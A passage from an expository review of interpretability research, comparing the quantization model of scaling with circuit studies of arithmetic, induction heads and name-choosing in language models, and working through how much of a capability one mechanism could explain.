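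The requirements trade off against one another, which gives the method a principled way to decide where one mechanism ends and another begins. Merging two mechanisms that work on different inputs makes a more complicated component, which counts as active even when only half of it is in use. Splitting a mechanism whose parts always work together means listing two components every time instead of one. The best division gives the shortest description of what the network does on typical inputs. A mechanism that spans several layers or handles a whole curve can still be one component.

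Braun's team tested this on toy networks with known mechanisms and largely recovered them, but the method took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced both problems. It splits each weight matrix into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction of activity and writes another. A small extra network learns to predict how much each piece matters on a given input. To check these predictions, the researchers randomly weaken the pieces predicted not to matter and see whether the output stays the same. The pieces are smaller than mechanisms, so someone still has to group them, and the experiments were again on small networks.

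Parameter decomposition comes closest of these methods to the definition of a quantum, because it directly tests which parts of a network can be removed without affecting a particular prediction. Its results still depend on the choice of data, since two mechanisms that always work together in one sample of text count as a single component but might count as two in another.

### Recovering quanta from a training run

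The quantization model suggests a different criterion, that the parts of a quantum are learned together. Minniti and colleagues, who proposed that frequency and difficulty jointly set the order of learning, applied this criterion to a transformer that turns numerals into English number names, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". The transformer had three layers and 29,196 parameters, and was trained on 300 numbers.

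At each stage of training, they estimated how much the update to each layer's parameters had lowered the loss on each word the network had to predict. The result is a table with words along one side and training time along the other. They then approximated the table as a sum of candidate quanta, each consisting of an unweighted list of the words that use it and a curve showing when the network learned it.

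There is no single answer to how many quanta number naming needs, even though it is about as tidy as a language task can be. The procedure adds one candidate at a time and stops when the next would explain less than a chosen share of the variation in its layer. It found 13 candidates with a threshold of 3 percent and 22 with a threshold of 1 percent. For a separate experiment, the team wrote a short Python program for naming numbers and divided it into 20 quanta by hand.

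The 13 all-or-nothing candidates also explained less of the variation than a standard decomposition with the same number of parts that could use graded and negative values. On words held back for testing, the candidates explained between 45 and 53 percent, depending on the layer, while the standard decomposition explained between 75 and 79 percent. Some of the difference arises because about a fifth of the total effect was negative, meaning that an update made a word harder to predict, and quanta that are only ever gained cannot represent that. A description in discrete quanta therefore leaves out a lot even in a simple case, though this doesn't show that the network learned gradually.

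Minniti and colleagues then built a second, more transparent network around the 13 candidates and trained it to imitate the first. The second network had 35.7 percent as many parameters as the first and, given the correct preceding words, chose the same next word 84.7 percent of the time. But when each network had to write out complete number names, the first was right 70.3 percent of the time and the second 45.7 percent. Small disagreements add up because a name contains several words and one mistake makes the whole name wrong.

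Some candidates had a recognisable function. One was active mainly when the remaining digits included tens or units. But for seven of the 13, no simple description accurately predicted when the candidate would be active. The original network made its worst errors on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002, but none of the parts inside the candidates dealt specifically with those zeros. The team notes that the original network might still handle zeros in a distributed way that the method would miss.

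The hand-written quanta were more useful in practice. Another transformer's accuracy on whole numbers rose from 84.9 to 94.7 percent when it was trained to match the intermediate steps of a network built from the Python program. This is a good argument for teaching networks a sensible set of parts, but it isn't evidence that they find those parts on their own. The recovered candidates come from a single training run. Minniti and colleagues say further work must check whether the same candidates reappear in other runs, and whether changing them in the rebuilt network corresponds to changing anything in the original.

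### What a complete explanation would cost

Even if researchers agreed on how to count mechanisms, there might be too many for anyone to explain them all. In the January 2026 essay, Michaud considers whether larger networks learn mechanisms that are needed ever more rarely, as in the original model, or mechanisms that are used often but are too hard for smaller networks to learn.

If the first possibility is right, a complete explanation has to cover a long tail of rarely used mechanisms. In a network that has learned a million quanta, with an α of 0.083, the 100 most common account for half of all quanta use. Someone who explained one mechanism an hour, starting with the most common, would cover that half in 100 hours and need another 114 years of continuous work to cover the rest. A larger network would have more mechanisms to explain, and each additional one would explain less of its behaviour.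 The second possibility is more hopeful. Each mechanism might be as intricate as the line-break counter and take months to understand, but it would also explain a noticeable part of the network's behaviour. Both possibilities can be true, with facts mostly of the first kind and some reasoning skills of the second.

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on practical safety problems and measuring progress by results. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and explain how those components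 interact. It now gives more weight to work that can help with safety within about 18 months, and to describing what models do at other levels of detail.

These decisions are weaker evidence about the structure of networks than they may appear. Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult, but many of the reasons for the decisions are about urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Anthropic needs to investigate cases in which its models have misbehaved. A team could believe that a model consists of a million separable mechanisms and still decide that finding them all would take too long.

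In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI argues for continuing this work. Gao compares understanding a mechanism to using a proper debugger on a program instead of adding print statements and guessing. An engineer who can see what is happening quickly discovers wrong assumptions that outside tests would miss. Gao also expects real understanding to carry over better to future models, which may differ a lot from present ones. Gao cites research on transformers trained so that almost all their weights are zero, which makes the circuits for simple tasks much smaller and easier to trace. The parts of these networks are easier to separate, which partly avoids the individuation problem, but the networks are less efficient, and findings about them may not hold for ordinary ones.

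Cammarata takes a more radically optimistic view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the company Goodfire (October 2026), arguing that researchers gave up too early on the network's own neurons. Many had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, and used autoencoders to separate them. Cammarata attributes the best-known examples of such neurons to flaws in an old image model and to poor tools. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, taken separately) had one main function. About 7 percent had two related functions, and between 2 and 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project in which Cammarata took part had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in a much older model.

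The new figures depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another began by detecting the letters "iy", adding "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata thinks that most neurons grow this way, from one job into related ones. If so, a person can understand a neuron without being able to say how many jobs it does.

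Cammarata's image models also suggest that larger networks refine what smaller ones have learned, whereas in the quantization model they keep the same quanta and add new ones. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car. In larger networks, several neurons for particular kinds replaced it. Each kind of car could count as a new quantum, but then the general car neuron would have to survive alongside the specific ones. Otherwise, the larger network has lost something the smaller one had learned.

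Goodfire's companion study found that only a small share of neuron activity matters much at any moment. Removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in a model raised its loss by only 2.9 percent, according to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). This is good evidence of sparsity, which is part of what the quantization hypothesis predicts, but it is less reassuring as a basis for explaining the model completely. On the Pythia scaling curve, a model with almost 30 percent fewer parameters would be expected to have a loss 2.9 percent higher. testingthewaters recalls that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate problems that nobody had yet seen. If rare mechanisms cause some of those problems, an explanation could account for nearly all of a model's average performance and still miss those mechanisms.

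## How much of a broad capability could one mechanism explain?

Nobody has a complete list of the mechanisms in a language model, so nobody has measured how much of its performance the most important one provides. The quantization model implies an answer through its formula for how often each quantum is used. The shares below are calculated from that formula and are only as reliable as its assumptions.

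### The first quantum's share of the loss

If every use of a quantum lowers the loss by the same amount, the quantum at rank *k* provides a fraction *p*<sub>*k*</sub> of all the loss reduction that a network could achieve by learning the whole list. For the first quantum, this fraction is

*p*<sub>1</sub> = 1 / ζ(1+α)

The Riemann zeta function ζ(1+α) is the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>1+α</sup> + 1/3<sup>1+α</sup> + …, in which the nth term represents the nth quantum. When α is close to zero, the terms shrink so slowly that the sum is very large and the first quantum's share, 1/ζ(1+α), is tiny. The sum is then about 1/α + 0.58, so the share is slightly less than α.

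The answer therefore depends heavily on α, and estimates of α for language vary widely. Michaud's team fitted the Pythia losses without a floor and got 0.083. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted the same losses with and without a floor in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. Including the floor nearly doubled the exponent, which would put it at about 0.16, and cut the mean squared error of the fit almost tenfold. The slope of the gradient clusters corresponds to 0.24, and the corrected Chinchilla fit gives 0.35.

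| α | Source | Share of the first quantum | Quanta needed for half | Quanta needed for 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | Pythia losses, no floor | 8% | 2,400 | 600 billion |
| 0.16 | Pythia losses, with a floor | 15% | 43 | 1 million |
| 0.24 | Sizes of gradient clusters | 21% | 10 | 8,400 |
| 0.35 | Corrected Chinchilla fit | 29% | 4 | 420 |

Half of the achievable improvement comes from thousands of quanta at one end of this range and from four at the other. The first quantum alone never provides half, because that would require ζ(1+α) to be below 2, which means an α above about 0.73.

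The figure of 600 billion assumes an infinite list of quanta, which no network could finish learning. For a network that has learned only a million quanta, the calculation uses the sum of the first million terms, which is 8.8 instead of 12.6 when α is 0.083. The first quantum then provides 11 percent of the network's improvement, the first 100 provide half, and the first 83,000 provide 90 percent. When α is 0.35, stopping at a million barely changes the first quantum's share, because all the later quanta together would add less than 1 percent.

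### Why the exponent is not enough

Fits that omit the loss floor tend to give smaller exponents, but fits that include it can also give small ones. In the SoftQ fit by Xu and colleagues, the data exponent for a model of unlimited size is 0.125, which implies an α of about 0.14 and a share of 13 percent for the most common quantum. That fit's floor is only 0.31 nats, which is implausibly low for web text.

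According to Videau and colleagues, this can happen because most training runs provide little information about the loss floor, and the other constants in the formula shift to compensate when the floor is estimated wrongly. They instead fitted the formula to differences in loss between pairs of runs, which cancels out the floor, and estimated the floor afterwards. This reduced most of the Chinchilla formula's errors in predicting losses outside the range it was fitted to.

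Even a precise exponent would describe only the range in which someone measured it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that an exponent applies to one family of models over the fitted interval, with a plateau in the loss on either side. The language models being tested have presumably already learned the most common quanta, so their loss curves reflect much rarer ones. The calculation extends the power law back to rank 1, the most common quantum, where nobody has checked that it holds.

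The first quantum's share depends heavily on that extension. If use frequencies were proportional to (*k* + 10)<sup>−(α+1)</sup> instead of *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>, the two lists of frequencies would be almost indistinguishable beyond the first few hundred ranks, and both would produce the same exponent in large models. But with an α of 0.35, the first quantum's share would fall from 29 percent to 3 percent. The share could also be larger than the table suggests if one very common quantum were used more often than the power law predicts.

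The calculation clearly goes wrong for the random walks that Barkeshli's team used as data. The walks followed about 50,000 random links, none much more common than the others, but the loss still fell as a power law, with an average parameter exponent of 1.03. If that exponent were α, one quantum would have provided more than 60 percent of the improvement, but nothing in the walks could account for that much.

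The exponent also changed with the training method. For two-layer transformers trained on web text, Barkeshli and colleagues found an average parameter exponent of 0.35. It rose to about 0.5 when they used shorter passages and a different rule for adjusting starting values and step sizes to the network's width. The corresponding shares for the first mechanism are 29 and 38 percent. In the quantization model, α comes from the text, so a change in training method shouldn't alter it this much.

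The assumption of equal gains matters about as much as the exponent. Michaud and colleagues also describe a version in which rarer quanta help more, where learning quantum *k* reduces the loss by −log *p*<sub>*k*</sub> on each use. With an α of 0.083, the first quantum reduces the loss by 2.5 nats per use and the millionth by 17.5. These larger gains partly offset the rarity of later quanta, so the first quantum's share of the total reduction falls from 8 percent under equal gains to 1.3 percent. With an α of 0.35, it falls from 29 percent to 8 percent.

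The gain per use could also be larger for common quanta. If use frequencies had an α of 0.083 and the gain per use fell with rank as *k*<sup>−0.27</sup>, the loss exponent would be about 0.35. The most common quantum would then help with 8 percent of tokens but provide 29 percent of the loss reduction.

### From all text to one capability

These shares are averages over ordinary text. An ability such as arithmetic uses only some of the quanta, and the largest share that any one quantum has within that ability depends on which quanta it uses.

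A capability might use every tenth quantum on the list. Each of its quanta is less common than the quantum of the same rank on the full list by a factor of 10<sup>1+α</sup>, so the shares within the capability match those in the table. If α is 0.35, the capability's most common quantum provides 29 percent of the capability but only 1.3 percent of the improvement on text as a whole.

A specialised capability that uses every quantum from rank *K* onwards, and none of the more common ones, gives a very different result. The largest share from any one quantum is about α/*K*. If *K* is 100 and α is 0.35, that share is 0.35 percent, and half of the capability depends on about 620 quanta. If α is 0.083, the share is below 0.1 percent, and half of the capability depends on more than 400,000 quanta.

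One quantum can also dominate a capability when α is small, because a small α limits only how much one quantum can provide across all text. For example, a capability might use only the quanta at ranks 10, 1,000 and 100,000. With an α of 0.083, the first is about 150 times as common as the second, so it provides 99 percent of the capability's loss reduction.

A test's author also weights skills by deciding how many questions require each one. If a test weights *m* independent skills equally, each accounts for 1/*m* of the score, however common it is in text. The quantum that provided 99 percent of the capability in the last example would account for a third of the score on a test that covered all three equally, and for the entire score if every question required only that quantum. A tester could therefore make the same mechanism look dominant or unimportant by choosing different questions.

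A sudden rise in the score could come from one mechanism or many. If it came from twenty quanta at ranks 1,000 to 1,019, models would learn them all at nearly the same size, and each would provide about 5 percent of the improvement.

### Three meanings of "explains"

In the calculations so far, a mechanism's explanatory share is the share of the loss that a network removes by learning it. Researchers might instead measure the share of items on which the mechanism is active, or how much the network's performance drops when they remove the mechanism. These measures can differ considerably for the same mechanism.

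The first two differ whenever gains are unequal. In a passage of 100 tokens, a mechanism that is active on 30 tokens and lowers the loss by 0.1 bits on each reduces the total loss by 3 bits. One that is active on a single token but lowers the loss there by 6 bits reduces the total by twice as much.

Removing a mechanism to measure its contribution adds a further complication, because mechanisms can depend on one another. On a test of 100 sums, 60 of which require carrying, a network that adds column by column but cannot carry would get 40 right, and one that can do both would get all 100. Carrying is useless without column addition, so removing column addition from the second network would lose all 100 correct answers, not just 40.

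| Measure | Column addition | Carrying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums on which the skill is active | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Points lost if the skill is removed | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Points gained if column addition is learned first | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Points gained if carrying is learned first | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The removal shares add up to 160 percent of the score because 60 of the sums depend on both skills and are counted twice. If every sum required carrying, the total would be 200 percent. Each removal measures the effect of losing one skill while the other remains, so the shares cannot be portions of a single whole. If removing a circuit halves a model's score, other circuits might still contribute to far more than the remaining half.

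The gains from learning the two skills always add up to 100 points, but each skill's share depends on which one the network learns first. One way to divide the credit, known in game theory as the Shapley value, is to average each skill's gain over all possible orders. This gives 70 points to column addition and 30 to carrying. It is a reasonable convention, though the average may include orders in which the network never learned the skills. The calculation also becomes difficult with many mechanisms, since 20 of them have more than two quintillion possible orders.

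The original quantization model avoids the problem by assuming that quanta are independent. Liu, Sun and colleagues criticise it for treating skills as separate contributions that add up, and for leaving their dependencies largely unexplored. If quanta are independent, learning one lowers the loss by the same amount whenever the network learns it, and removing it raises the loss by that amount. In the example of the 100 sums, dependence between just two skills makes these amounts differ.

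### What removal and restoration show

Researchers often measure a mechanism's role with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity recorded on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher can run the model on the Colosseum prompt and insert some activity from the Louvre prompt. If the model no longer answers "Rome", the replaced activity was necessary for that answer. The researcher can also run the model on the Louvre prompt and insert some activity from the Colosseum prompt. If the model now answers "Rome", the inserted activity was sufficient to restore that answer.

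The two tests can disagree, depending on how the parts are connected. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate:

- In an AND gate, the output requires every part. Removing either of two parts loses the whole effect, and restoring only one brings nothing back.
- In an OR gate, either part is enough. Removing one loses almost nothing, and restoring one brings everything back.
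- In an ADDER gate, each part makes its own contribution, which is what independent quanta would do.

Chen and colleagues found that AND gates in language models often connect different functions a task requires, while OR gates typically connect backup routes for the same function.

They illustrate the gates with a toy circuit that adds the output of an AND gate to that of an OR gate, each with two parts. If both gates contribute equally, removing either part of the AND gate alone reduces the output by 50 percent, while removing either part of the OR gate alone has no effect. The four reductions add up to 100 percent, but the parts of the OR gate get no credit even though together they provide half the output. Removal shares can therefore add up to 100 percent even when a researcher has divided the credit incorrectly.

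Backup components usually compensate only partly for a removed component. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a mechanism that normally provides 60 percent of an effect would make it appear to provide only 18 percent.

The measured share also depends on what researchers put in place of the original activity. Setting it to zero can push a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so some of the damage may have little to do with the mechanism's function. Using activity from a similar prompt is usually less disruptive, but it reveals only the components that respond to the difference between the prompts. For example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that distinguish the two leaders but miss any that make the model answer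 with a country's name, because both prompts need them.

Sufficiency tests also tend to favour parts near the output. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output alone recovers the answer, because that output already includes the head's contribution. Restoring the head alone does not, because the neuron also depends on "Peace". Yet removing either the head or the neuron breaks the circuit.

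### An early mechanism that many others use

The difference between necessity and sufficiency matters most for a mechanism that many others rely on. Suppose that all 100 questions on a test require the model to read numerals, and that each question also requires one of 20 procedures, with five questions for each procedure. Removing the ability to read numerals reduces the score to zero, while removing any one procedure lowers it by 5 percent. But a model that can only read numerals answers no questions correctly, and if a model learns to read numerals first, its score improves only when it learns the procedures. Reading numerals therefore accounts for all of the capability when measured by removal, but none of it when measured by what it achieves alone or by how much the score improved when the model learned it.

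Induction heads may play a partly similar role in in-context learning. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance at predicting artificial sequences to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect, so general damage to the models doesn't explain the result.

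That experiment shows that a mechanism is necessary for one kind of task, but other parts of a model can be just as necessary. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from several small models and, in a separate run, the MLP block in the same layer, which processes each token's information without looking at other tokens. Removing the block damaged copying at least as much as removing the head. If copying requires both parts together, removing either one could cause a large loss, so the two losses can't be treated as separate shares of the ability. In the GPT-2 family, removing the strongest head had only a weak effect or none distinguishable from chance, perhaps because other heads did the same work.

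These heads also do not account for everything a model does with earlier text. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words as units of meaning. The token-copying heads are vital for repeating nonsense strings, which have no meaning to copy. The word-copying heads are responsible for tasks such as translating single words. When Feucht's team removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

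A finished model may also need a mechanism that wasn't needed for the capability to develop. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that removing an induction head shows only that the model needs it at that stage of training. To learn whether the head's formation caused the improvement, researchers have to change the training process. Olsson's team did this with the architectural change that let one-layer models build the circuit. The same change made the improvement come earlier in deeper models, which is good evidence that forming the circuit can cause the improvement.

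A different intervention shows that models do not always need the usual sudden formation of induction circuits to learn in context. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method that excludes from the loss the tokens that an induction head could predict, which gives models much less incentive to learn to copy. The models could still learn from a few examples in the prompt to do tasks that copying alone cannot solve.

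## What have studies of particular abilities found inside models?

### Choosing between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the most thorough explanations of a language model's behaviour, though for a very narrow task. It traces how GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it directs attention away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Induction heads usually help predict the next word, but here later heads use their output to locate the first "John".

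Wang's team measured performance with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. On average, the logit for "Mary" exceeded the logit for "John" by 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. When the team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the gap was still 87 percent as large. Researchers call this kind of measure a circuit's faithfulness.

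The 87 percent applies only to the choice between the two names. The averages came from similar sentences with three different names, so they preserved the information that a name should come next. The team also left the MLP blocks intact. Removing every MLP block after the first layer destroyed the ability, so the 26 heads depend on a large part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover.

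No single group of heads is indispensable either. When the team removed all the name movers at once, the gap shrank by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over. In a stricter test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, which should have the same effect on both if the circuit is complete. It usually did, but a targeted search found sets of heads for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original gap. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came closer to the full model's score than the 26-head circuit did, so the score alone isn't enough to tell which description is right.

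The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for the ordinary sentences.

The faithfulness score depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in several reasonable ways, such as cutting connections between heads instead of replacing whole outputs. Some results were above 100 percent, meaning the circuit separated the names more strongly than the whole model did. Others were below zero, meaning it scored the wrong name higher. The order of averaging also affects the score. If the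 model's gap between the names is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1, dividing the circuit's average gap by the model's gives 89 percent, but calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives 138 percent.

Several circuits can also fit the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found multiple circuits that reproduced a small network's behaviour without error, and more than one valid interpretation of a given circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that discovery methods find circuits with different structures that carry out the same computation. Two circuits found in a model may therefore reflect a single mechanism, and a circuit with a high score may not be the only one that fits.

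### Arithmetic as many simple rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied problems such as "226 − 68 =" in four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer. This circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The score compares the logit of the right answer with the highest logit on problems the full model already solves, so it doesn't mean that the circuit alone would solve 96 percent of problems.

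Within those MLP blocks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for high faithfulness. Most of them seem to apply a simple rule, which the team calls a heuristic. One neuron, for example, is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. In a simplified example, a second neuron might raise the logits of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers from 140 to 160. The only number whose logit all three raise is 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule.

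Removing all the neurons for one type of rule reduced accuracy on the relevant problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent. The model could still solve many of them because several rules apply to each one. When the team removed neurons for several of the rules that applied to a problem, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

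The rules look like good candidates for quanta, but the team's other findings fit the all-or-nothing version of the quantization model less well. In Pythia-6.9B, the final set of rules formed gradually over training. Llama3-8B had relevant rules even when it gave a wrong answer. The problems it got wrong had more associated neurons, on average, than those it got right, but the neurons raised the correct answer's logit by slightly less in total. Performance therefore depends on how strongly the rules act as well as on whether the network has learned them.

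### Do symbols, words and code use the same neurons?

Arithmetic would involve even more mechanisms if each way of writing a problem needed its own rules. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared problems written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code, using three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked the important neurons separately for each format and kept those that appeared in all three lists. For addition and subtraction, the models kept nearly all of their performance when the team left these shared neurons unchanged and replaced the activity of other neurons in the later layers with averages.

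Naganna's team then took problems that a model solved in one format but not another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

One study concludes that most failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of different circuits. The experiment is good evidence that the same late neurons help produce the answer in every format, but weaker evidence about why the model failed. If an early layer had encoded a word problem incorrectly, replacing the activity of later neurons could still produce the right answer.

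On average, only 31 percent of the shared neurons matched exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats, although the sets overlapped considerably. The rate was 54 percent for addition and 20 percent for multiplication.

### Arithmetic as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent each number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix.

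Adding two numbers then amounts to adding angles. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, each step of one is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Their sum, 432 degrees, is one full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. The line and the circle that repeats every 100 numbers give information about the answer's size. In GPT-J, attention heads move the two helices to the last token position, the MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks convert it into an answer.

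To test this account, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's internal activity for a number with the activity their formula predicted. The predicted activity restored the right answer's logit 86 percent as much as the real activity did. They also found that GPT-J could complete 80 percent of prompts with all but 1 percent of its neurons held at their averages. When they used the formula to supply the inputs to the remaining 1 percent, the model performed about 75 percent as well as it did with the real inputs.

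Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the central step of the proposed algorithm, in which the model combines two angles into one. They say the algorithm may be "one method of an ensemble". Llama3.1-8B was the most accurate of the three models, but the helix for the sum had less effect in it than in the other two.

The two accounts of arithmetic may describe many of the same neurons. A neuron whose input varies with the circle for 10 could be most active when the answer has a particular last digit, a pattern Nikankin's team would classify as a rule about remainders. A neuron whose input varies with the circle for 100 could be active over a range of answers, as in the rule about 150 to 180. If so, arithmetic uses one shared representation of numbers and many neurons that each respond to part of it.

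Researchers still disagree about whether those neurons together carry out one coherent algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues think features based on circles are only part of the explanation, and the evidence on operations other than addition supports them. About 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. The helix formula restored 95 percent of the effect when GPT-J subtracted 23 from a number, but only 66 percent when it multiplied by 1.5. Arithmetic therefore involves overlapping sets of mechanisms, even in models that represent numbers in a common way.

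### Two definitions of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. If the examples have scrambled answers, adding these heads' usual output for the task can make a model do the task anyway. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had found that some function-vector heads behave like induction heads and others don't.

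Yin and Steinhardt examined 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2 percent of induction heads and the top 2 percent of function-vector heads did not overlap. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task, followed by a new case. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did little more damage than removing random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads stayed in place.

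The result was different for the measure Olsson's team had used, which compares the loss early and late in a passage. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. Either kind of head can therefore look like the main mechanism of "in-context learning", depending on whether the term means learning from examples or making better predictions later in a text.

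To measure the separate effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt left in place the heads that scored highly on both measures. This avoids crediting induction with the work of function-vector heads, but it also leaves out any contribution that induction makes through the heads that do both.

These heads can also change function during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads and lost much of that behaviour as they developed the new one. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction may help the more complex mechanism develop, though they haven't tested whether preventing induction would stop function-vector heads from forming. The quantization model,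 in which networks only add pieces, is compatible with this change if other heads still perform the old function.

### Tracing individual prompts

Studies of a single task begin with some idea of what to look for. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that can start from any prompt. The researchers train a substitute for a model's MLP blocks that imitates the blocks' output using features that are easier for people to interpret. An attribution graph then shows which features influenced one another as the model produced its answer.

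A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit. The line and the circles in the helix account divide the task similarly. Even one sum can therefore depend on mechanisms working in parallel.

Other graphs showed one mechanism serving several purposes. When researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active, and other features put the result into the right language. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Larger models may therefore rely more on shared mechanisms, at least for translation and similar tasks.

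The researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so this figure is not the share of the model's behaviour that the graphs explained. The successful explanations were also incomplete. Since each graph describes one prompt, even a perfect graph would not show how much of a broad ability its mechanisms support.

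### Separating shared and specialised computation

Researchers can also look for shared machinery without first identifying any circuit. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used the loss's curvature, which describes how sharply the loss changes when the weights move in a given direction. Averaged over all text, curvature is high in directions the model uses for many kinds of text and low in directions that matter only for reciting one memorised passage, though it may be high for that passage.

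The team removed low-curvature directions from the MLP blocks in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, then measured how much of its performance the model kept on several kinds of task.

| Type of task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

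The results for facts suggest a long tail. Accuracy fell by as much as 78 percent on the rarest relations, such as a company and its chief executive, but barely changed on the most common, such as a country and its largest city. The frequency ranking was approximate and came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

The damage was quite specific to arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder benchmark, its mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while its computer science score stayed at about 26 percent. Merullo and colleagues conclude that precise calculation uses narrow, specialised directions, which fits the finding that many neurons each apply a simple rule.

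The resilience of logical reasoning is evidence that it relies on machinery other tasks also use, but doesn't show that this machinery is a single mechanism. The edit left most layers untouched, and the remaining directions could contain many separate mechanisms, each serving many kinds of text. The edit also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase in loss of about 0.18 nats per token.

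### Does the largest share fall as abilities broaden?

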